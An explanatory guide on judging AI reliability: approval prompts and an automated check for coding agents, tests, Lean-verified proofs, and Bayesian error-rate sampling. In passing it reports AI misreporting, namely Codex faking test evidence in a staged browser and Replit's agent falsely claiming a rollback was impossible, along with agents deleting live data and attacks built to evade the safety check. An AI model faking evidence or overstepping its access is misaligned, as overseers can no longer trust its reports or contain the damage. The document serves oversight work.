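The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose. Someone whose own database is at stake has more reason to read the prompt and is more likely to know which database is live. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own work, but the study shows that people can approve a plainly dangerous command when it arrives among many routine ones.

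The decline over a session is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click quickly may be more likely to get through 50 prompts, which could explain part of the drop. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it announced the study along with its decision to make the automated check the default on most of its paid plans.

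People are much better at blocking unsafe requests when they expect them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to each judge 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests were unsafe, and the volunteers had no other task. With a conventional prompt, they blocked 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate in Anthropic's study.

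The other 55% weren't all due to carelessness, because a prompt may not contain the information a reviewer needs. In one of the researchers' examples, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but several steps earlier the agent had filled the file with the raw invoices. Even a careful reviewer couldn't discover this from the prompt.

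Volunteers who also saw the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's steps blocked 67.5% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the same facts organised around what the action would cause blocked 76%, though the difference between these two groups could be due to chance. But with the display organised around effects, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and volunteers rejected 14% of the harmless requests instead of 8%.

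Uninformative approval prompts also cause problems outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows everything the script contains. These counts can't show how often approval fails, since the 290 reports include only cases that went wrong.

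Anthropic's data from ordinary use suggest that people pay little attention to individual approval prompts. Users approve 97% of them, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Some of these rejections may be matters of taste, but they suggest that people read a plan more closely than the fiftieth command they are asked to approve. Even people who review code carefully may not check each action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

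Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. It found seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

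This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit their work. The percentages also describe flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the safety systems flag more trivial problems in sessions with the automated check, perhaps because those sessions run longer, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be lower even if the check prevented no serious harm.

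The automated check makes mistakes too. It works from the user's messages and the agent's actions but excludes the agent's explanations, so that they can't lead it to approve something it shouldn't. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in its employees' sessions. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be from 9% to 30%, and the 52 include only actions that had been noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but treated a vague request from the user as permission. In a later test, even after Anthropic had strengthened the check, it missed 7% of artificial attacks designed to get past it.

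The earlier version also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by mistake. At that rate, a user with 100 actions per session would get a false alarm every two or three sessions. Because dangerous actions are rare, most of what the check blocks may well be harmless. This is tolerable because after a false alarm the agent usually just looks for another way to do the task.

For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves. The formula shows why this makes sense even though people in one study caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Suppose a change has a one-in-1,000 chance of an error that would cost $1 million. The expected loss is $1,000 and a ten-minute review costs about $17, so the review pays for itself even if it catches only 2% of such errors. Someone who sets aside ten minutes for one important change will probably also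 catch a larger share of errors than someone who clicks through prompts all afternoon. The best use of those minutes is to find out what the change will do, which may take more than reading the command.

### Tests as grounds for trusting code

A good test gives a programmer reason to trust code without trusting whoever wrote it. Luu (2026), in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, describes an extreme case from before language models. Centaur, which designed computer processors, had about 1,000 machines constantly running tests for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers. About 80% of the machines ran newly generated tests. The rest repeated old tests, most of which had once found a bug, and the full set of old tests took three months to run.

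Colleagues at Centaur didn't review each other's code unless someone asked for a second opinion, yet the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Keeping the bug rate that low took a lot of testing, about 55% of the company's effort by Luu's estimate. Luu now feels comfortable shipping AI-written code that no person has reviewed, if the tests are good enough.

A program generated random inputs for almost all of Centaur's tests. Running many such tests catches rare defects that a short list of examples would probably miss. If a defect affects one input in 1,000, twenty random tests have a 2% chance of finding it, and 10,000 have a more than 99.99% chance.

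A random test still needs a way to recognise a wrong result, and even a million passed tests are good evidence only that the code has the property they test for. To test the earlier function that counts the days between two dates, the programmer could pick three dates at random and check that the count from the first to the second, plus the count from the second to the third, equals the count from the first to the third. This test needs no list of right answers, but a function that gives every year 365 days would always pass it, because its errors add up consistently. Comparing the function with an independent calendar program would expose the mistake almost at once.

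Luu thinks the tests that language models write by default are poor. A compiler engineer whom Luu quotes calls them thorough enough "to smuggle a feature through human code review". Models can also write programs that generate random tests. These programs find real bugs in most projects within minutes but miss basic cases, so a person has to tell the model which inputs to vary and how. When one model writes both the code and the tests, the same mistake about the task may appear in both, and the tests will then pass.

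Evidence of a test can also be false. In 2025 Luu asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex named one and said that a test had confirmed it. When Luu asked for proof, Codex produced a convincing video in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that Codex had staged the failure in an artificial browser environment. It is safer to run the test oneself, or to have it run by software that the agent can't alter.

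Requiring agents to run code is still worthwhile. When Luu asked agents to explain when a bug had appeared, about half of the explanations were completely wrong. Telling the agents to test each explanation by running code removed most of the wrong ones and worked better than having several agents check each other's reasoning.

Luu's account is one expert's experience, and readers can't verify Centaur's bug count from it. Processors also have unusually exact specifications, though Luu reports that the same methods have worked on every kind of software tried since. The account is good evidence that heavy testing can replace human review, but it doesn't show how often other teams would succeed. Luu also warns that when agents produce large volumes of code, anything the tests don't protect quickly gets worse. For example, code can pass every test for correct results and still become slower with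 each change.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Testing covers only some of the possible inputs, whereas a proof covers all of them. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a mathematical statement and a proof of it. A small program called the kernel then checks every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, however persuasive the explanation around it.

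On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day. Human experts check Mathlib, which is Lean's main library of mathematics.

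They could do this so quickly because nobody had to follow the argument. They used four questions that Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had set out eight days earlier. Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean? Does Lean process all of the code without errors? Does the code prove that exact statement? Do independent checkers accept the proof?

The first question was easy to answer here because Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined. Dozens of people then compiled the code. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems assumed only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a proof that assumes what it is supposed to show.

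To answer the third question, the community wrote the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to that statement. Without this comparison, code could prove a theorem with the right name but a different meaning.

The last question matters because a checker is a program and can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. He has not seen an AI agent exploit one without instructions to do so. Still, the community ran several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, because such checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. The checkers read an exported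 copy of the proof that contained no executable code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with them.

Checking a proof can also require safeguards that limit damage. Anthropic asked the mathematician behind the Xena blog to examine 13 million lines of AI-written Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem. Such code could in principle delete his files, so he sandboxed it on his own machine before trying to compile it. The machine quickly ran out of memory, and he managed to compile the code only on a much larger one that Anthropic let him use.

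All this makes errors in the proof itself extremely unlikely to survive. However, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the one they intended. Suppose that 30% of AI-written proofs contain an invalid step and 3% prove the wrong statement. A perfect checker would catch every invalid step, but 3% of the proofs would still prove the wrong statement. An expert with an hour to spare should therefore spend it checking the statement.

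Mistakes in a statement can be small. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number of at least 3. Xena gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because it also allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement, though nobody could prove it. It is more dangerous to include a condition that no number can meet, because the statement is then trivially true and Lean will correctly accept a proof of it, even though the result is worthless.

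A proof may also be right but cover less than readers assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle a question open since 1960, but its code proves a less general corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but someone who hears only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily believe that a computer has checked the main theorem.

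For some theorems, checking the statement is itself a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines, many of them written by AI. Xena's writer has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. Even when the statement is correct, a mathematician still has to judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

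The same method works for software if someone can write down exactly what a program should do. A programmer could prove that a function that counts the days between two dates matches its specification for every possible pair of dates, which no number of tests can show. But if the specification makes every fourth year a leap year, the function will be wrong for any period that includes the end of February 1900, because 1900 was not a leap year. The checker would still accept the proof, because the programmer's mistake is in the specification.

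## Estimating reliability on one's own tasks

The risk of relying on an output depends on the error rate, and nobody has measured that rate for most people's work. One person with a spreadsheet can measure it in a few hours by checking a random sample of outputs against a source. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method that the US standards body NIST has drafted for organisations that want to design their own tests.

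### Drawing and checking a sample

Suppose an analyst uses a chatbot to copy figures from companies' annual reports into tables. She first writes down the class of task, such as "revenue and profit from annual reports in English, with the PDF attached". If she suspects that the chatbot makes more errors on scanned reports, she puts them in a separate class.

Next, she defines an error, before looking at any results. A figure might count as wrong if it differs from the report by more than rounding, or has the wrong year, currency or unit. If she decides afterwards which slips count, she can get almost any error rate she likes. She also has to choose whether to count errors by figure or by table, because one wrong figure makes a whole table wrong.

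Next she lists every output, including the ones she threw away, and uses a random number generator to pick which to check. Suppose 40 of her 400 figures are wrong. If she checks only the 50 that look suspicious and finds 20 errors, she may conclude that the chatbot is wrong 40% of the time, and she will miss the other 20 errors among the figures she trusted. She can still check all the suspicious ones if she adds a random sample of the rest. If 4 of 70 randomly chosen unsuspicious figures are wrong, she can expect about 20 errors among all 350 of them. Adding the 20 she found among the suspicious figures gives about 40 errors in 400, or 10%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses the same kind of reweighting for safety-related AI systems, counting each class of test case according to how often it occurs in real use.

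The check needs a source that doesn't depend on the AI, in this case the annual report. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes how Claude summarized a paper as having proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poetry workshops and didn't look at memory. Illingworth noticed the error only because he had co-written the paper. In his own use, he has since seen invented references nearly disappear, and he now mostly sees overclaims, such as a correlation presented as a cause. Checking only that a source exists would miss these.

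The analyst should also look up the right figure before she looks at the chatbot's. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), people labelled outputs on a form that displayed an AI judge's verdict, and the researchers concede that this biases the labels towards that verdict. Finally, she should record every result, right or wrong, with the exact model version and the other facts that make a report usable.

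### What a clean sample shows

Suppose she checks 60 random figures and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, this would happen with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, and at higher rates it would happen even less often. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 5%. More generally, (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 0.05 when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the limit after *n* clean checks is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

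Sixty clean checks are thus still consistent with one error in every 20 figures. She would need 300 clean checks to bring the limit down to 1%. After 15, the limit is still 18%. The software for small AI evaluations that Arawjo (2026) provides in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

The usual textbook margin of error doesn't work for such small samples. If 60 checks find no errors, the margin is zero, which would mean the chatbot's error rate is known to be exactly zero. If 40 checks find one error, the estimate is 2.5% plus or minus 4.8 points, a range that includes negative error rates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this method for fewer than a few hundred data points and finds Bayesian intervals much more reliable.

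The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the checks are independent. Sixty figures copied from one report in one conversation may all be right or wrong for the same reason, so they provide much less evidence than 60 independent checks. Checking a few figures from each of many reports is better.

### Combining a sample with earlier knowledge

The 3/*n* rule doesn't account for anything the analyst knew before the checks. A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each possible error rate was beforehand. A convenient prior is the Beta distribution, whose two numbers work like counts of earlier errors and earlier correct outputs. Beta(2, 18) is roughly what someone would believe after finding 2 errors in 20 checks. Its mean is 2/20, or 10%, and it puts 95% of the probability between about 1% and 26%.

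She then checks 40 figures and finds one error. To update the prior, she adds the one error to the first number and the 39 correct figures to the second:

Beta(2 + 1, 18 + 39) = Beta(3, 57)

The new mean is 3/60, or 5%, with 95% of the probability between about 1% and 12%. This is higher than the 2.5% in her sample because the prior makes up a third of the total.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure, for a particular user's mix of tasks. Under Beta(3, 57), the chance that the analyst's next 20 figures are all correct is (57 × 58 × 59)/(77 × 78 × 79), or 41%. Even with an error rate of 5%, she should expect most batches of 20 to contain a mistake.

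People may reasonably disagree about the prior, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a set of priors and report the range of results. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does the same. If one of the analyst's colleagues thinks 30% is a better starting point than 10%, he might use Beta(6, 14), which the same 40 checks turn into Beta(7, 53), with a mean of about 12%. If 5% and 12% lead to the same decision, the two colleagues don't need to agree on a prior. Otherwise, a larger sample will bring their estimates closer together.

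The mean is also better than the upper limit for estimating losses. After 60 clean checks, the analyst's original prior becomes Beta(2, 78), with a mean of 2.5%, half the upper limit from the 3/*n* rule. If she used the limit as her error rate, she would expect twice the loss and might give up a useful tool. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* advises that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and warns that upper limits chosen out of caution can backfire in this way.

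### Why a sample can't rule out rare disasters

A sample like the analyst's can measure common errors but gives almost no information about rare ones. If a coding agent destroys data once in 10,000 sessions, there is a 99.4% chance that 60 sessions will pass without an incident. A team would need 30,000 sessions without an incident to bring the 95% upper limit on the failure rate down to one in 10,000, which would take about six years at 20 sessions per working day.

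Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that if software for an aircraft or industrial plant has run for some time without failing, and we started with no other knowledge about it, there is only an even chance that it will run for as long again without a failure. A common requirement for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing by testing alone that a system typically runs that long before failing would take a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. They conclude that anyone who is confident about such a system after a feasible test must have been nearly as confident before it.

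Developers can do somewhat better than users. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that tests usually contain hundreds to thousands of requests, whereas deployed models handle billions a day. They measured how likely each test request was to produce a harmful answer, even when it normally didn't, and extrapolated from the riskiest requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. But that is a wide margin, and the method assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones.

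The classical formulas also assume a fixed mix of tasks, a fixed environment and a single definition of failure, and Rabanser and colleagues point out that none of these assumptions holds for agents yet. A team that wants protection from a rare disaster is therefore better off limiting the damage with a sandbox or a backup, which helps even when the failure rate is unknown.

### Starting from a published study

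A prior can come from a published test, provided that the test resembles the user's own work. Four comparisons matter most.

| Feature | Example of a mismatch | What it does to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | A study of case law, for questions about tax | Could be too high or too low |
| Model generation | Answers from 2024, for a model from late 2026 | Probably too high |
| Settings | A chatbot without search, for one with search | Probably too high for recent facts |
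| Definition of error | Omissions count, but the user minds only false statements | Too high, unless the study also counts false statements separately |

Suppose a study found 20 errors in 200 outputs. If it matched the analyst's work perfectly, she could use Beta(20, 180) as her prior, which has a mean of 10% and a 95% range of about 6% to 15%. If the study tested older models on somewhat different documents, she can keep the mean but count the 200 outputs as only 20, which gives Beta(2, 18) and a much wider range. Without this discount, her own result of one error in 40 would lower the estimate only from 10% to 8.75%, because the study has five times as many outputs as her sample.

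No formula gives the right discount. Littlewood and Strigini noted that engineers had no convincing measure of how similar two software products are, and there doesn't seem to be one for language models and tasks either. Cutting the weight by half for a small mismatch and by three quarters or more for a large one is a crude convention, but much better than copying the published percentage. If the direction of a mismatch is clear, the mean should move too. If the analyst found 12 errors in her 40 checks, she should suspect that the study measured something else and rely on her own data.

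Some studies report separate error rates for different kinds of question, and users can weight these by how often they ask each kind. For example, Saturn failed on 46% of easy financial questions and 88% of hard ones, so someone whose questions are 90% easy and 10% hard would start from an estimate of about 50% instead of the published average.

### Learning from related tasks

The analyst may also have several kinds of document and only a few checks for some of them. If she treats each kind separately, the small samples give wild estimates. If she combines them all, she loses real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that pulls each estimate towards the group's average, and pulls hardest where there are few checks. A simple version is

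(errors + *K* × group average) / (checks + *K*)

where *K* is the number of checks that the group's average is worth. With *K* = 20 and an overall error rate of 10%, the results might look like this:

| Source of the figures | Checks | Errors | Separate estimate | Partly pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual reports | 60 | 3 | 5% | 6% |
| Press releases | 35 | 5 | 14% | 13% |
| Scanned letters | 5 | 2 | 40% | 16% |

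The estimate for annual reports hardly changes because it rests on 60 checks. The estimate for scanned letters changes a lot because two errors in five letters could easily be bad luck. It is still the highest of the three, so scanned letters are the obvious place for the next 20 checks.

Here *K* is an assumption. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that estimates the amount of pooling from how much the groups differ, and recommends it especially for tests with fewer than 20 data points. Researchers can also check whether pooling helps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports analyses of five laboratory tasks, both separately and with partial pooling, and uses a pooled model chosen after comparing how well the models predicted data left out of the fit.

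Pooling makes sense only when success at one task is evidence about success at another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues let results for Python inform estimates for C++ but treat coding and law as independent. Scanned letters may fit poorly in the analyst's group, since a model can read text perfectly and still struggle with a blurred image. If she has seen that the scans are barely legible, she should use a smaller *K* for them.

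### Two colleagues and one agent

At a software company, one colleague reports that a coding agent rewrote the billing service flawlessly. Another says that nobody should use the agent because it destroyed customer data. Their manager has to decide what the agent may do.

Both colleagues left out details the manager needs. The first didn't say which tests the new service passed, how long it has been running, or how many failed attempts came before it. The second didn't say whether the data were live or a copy, what access the agent had, whether anyone has traced the deletion to the agent, or whether a backup restored the data. Neither mentioned the model version or how many other sessions were unremarkable.

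Even complete answers might not show that either colleague is wrong. Suppose 95% of the agent's changes work as intended, and it destroys data in one of every 500 sessions in which it can reach the live database. In 1,000 such sessions a year, the company would expect about 950 good changes and two sessions that destroy data, with an 86% chance of at least one. Both stories could come from the same session if the new code passed every test but the script that moved the old records deleted some of them.

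The manager therefore has someone review 40 randomly chosen past sessions. The reviewer finds one faulty change and no destroyed data. With a prior of Beta(2, 18), the estimated rate of faulty changes is 5%. For destroyed data, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 7.5%, nearly 40 times the rate of one in 500, so the sample is too small to show whether the second colleague's experience was rare.

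She decides to rely on the agent for code in a sandbox. If tests catch 80% of faulty changes, 1% of all changes will still contain a fault. At $500 per fault, that averages $5 per change, probably much less than the programmers' time would cost. She bases the decision on the sample and the tests, not on the first colleague's success.

She refuses to give the agent access to the live database. If an incident costs $50,000, the expected loss is $100 a session at a rate of one in 500 and $3,750 at the upper limit, and she can't tell which is closer to the truth. The agent can work on a copy, and a person can run the finished script on the live data after confirming that the backup restores properly. Another 100 clean sessions shouldn't change her mind, but she might reconsider if there were a limit on what the agent could delete, or a delay during which the team could undo a deletion.

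The agent also makes factual claims. In its summary of the rewrite, it wrote that every customer record had been transferred and that the maker of an old payment library no longer supports it. The 40 reviews concerned code, so they aren't evidence about these claims, and neither are the two colleagues' stories. The team can check the claims by counting the records in both databases and looking at the library maker's website. A claim that something can't be undone is also worth checking, because Replit's agent was wrong when it told Jason Lemkin that a rollback was impossible.

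### Objections to checking

Illingworth needs about two minutes to open a source and check a figure, and perhaps ten to read around it. When people tell him that this cancels out the time AI saved, he asks whether their reputation isn't worth it. A better reply is that most outputs don't need a check once a sample has shown how often they are wrong. Sixty checks at two minutes each take two hours. If the chatbot saves the analyst five minutes per figure on 1,000 figures a year, it saves 83 hours. But if the sample shows that errors are so common and serious that she must check every output, and each check takes longer than doing the work by hand, the objection is right and she should do it by hand. If no plausible result would change what she does, as with restaurant suggestions, she can skip the sample.

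Companies often update a model without changing its name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 model services hourly for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes are widespread. At one host, it detected an average of 2.2 changes per service per year, though it didn't measure whether they made answers better or worse. Some changes are large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT-5's behaviour in long conversations. When researchers repeated the test two months later on the model of the same name, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed.

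At 2.2 changes a year, an analyst would typically have several months to finish a sample that takes a few hours. She can also ask for a dated version if the provider offers one. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that all nine providers it examined offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently refers to. Even with a fixed version, the instructions or filters around the model can still change.

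After an update, she can also run the same documents through the new version and compare the results with the figures she has already checked. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies do this automatically and block an update that fails. She can then give the old estimate less weight. For example, she could turn Beta(3, 57) into Beta(1, 19), which has the same mean of 5% but counts for only 20 checks. She can then update this estimate with a fresh random sample.

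Having a second AI check the first is cheap, but the two often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the most confident errors of one AI grader. Other AI graders, including more expensive models, repeated 96% of them, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. Some of these "errors" may arise because people and models apply a grading scale with different strictness, but that would still mislead a user who wanted to know what a person would think.

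The best reply is to use a source that isn't a model, such as the original document, a calculation or a count of records. If that is too slow for every output, people can check some of them to measure the AI checker's own mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the correction

true share correct = (share passed + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)

where *q*₁ is the share of correct outputs that the checker passes and *q*₀ the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. Suppose it passes 95% of all outputs, with *q*₁ at 98% and *q*₀ at only 40%. The true share correct is then 0.35/0.38, or 92%, so the error rate is about 8% instead of the apparent 5%.

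This correction needs enough wrong outputs to estimate *q*₀. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* tried such a correction with only three examples of the relevant kind, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. At an error rate of 8%, a person would have to check about 190 random outputs to find 15 wrong ones, and those checks would already give a decent estimate without the AI checker. The correction is therefore most useful to someone with thousands of outputs to monitor.

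### When to decline

Sometimes a person should not rely on the output at all. This is clearest when an action could do serious, irreversible harm and no safeguard limits the loss, because no one could practically check enough outputs to show that such harm is rare enough. A person should also not rely on the output when an error would matter and neither they nor anyone they can ask could recognise one. For example, someone who can't read a contract's language can't measure the error rate of a chatbot's translation, however many contracts they have it translate.

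An output can still be useful when you decide not to rely on it. The reader of that contract can use the translation to decide which clauses to ask a lawyer about, as long as they don't sign based on it or assume that clauses are safe because they look harmless in translation.
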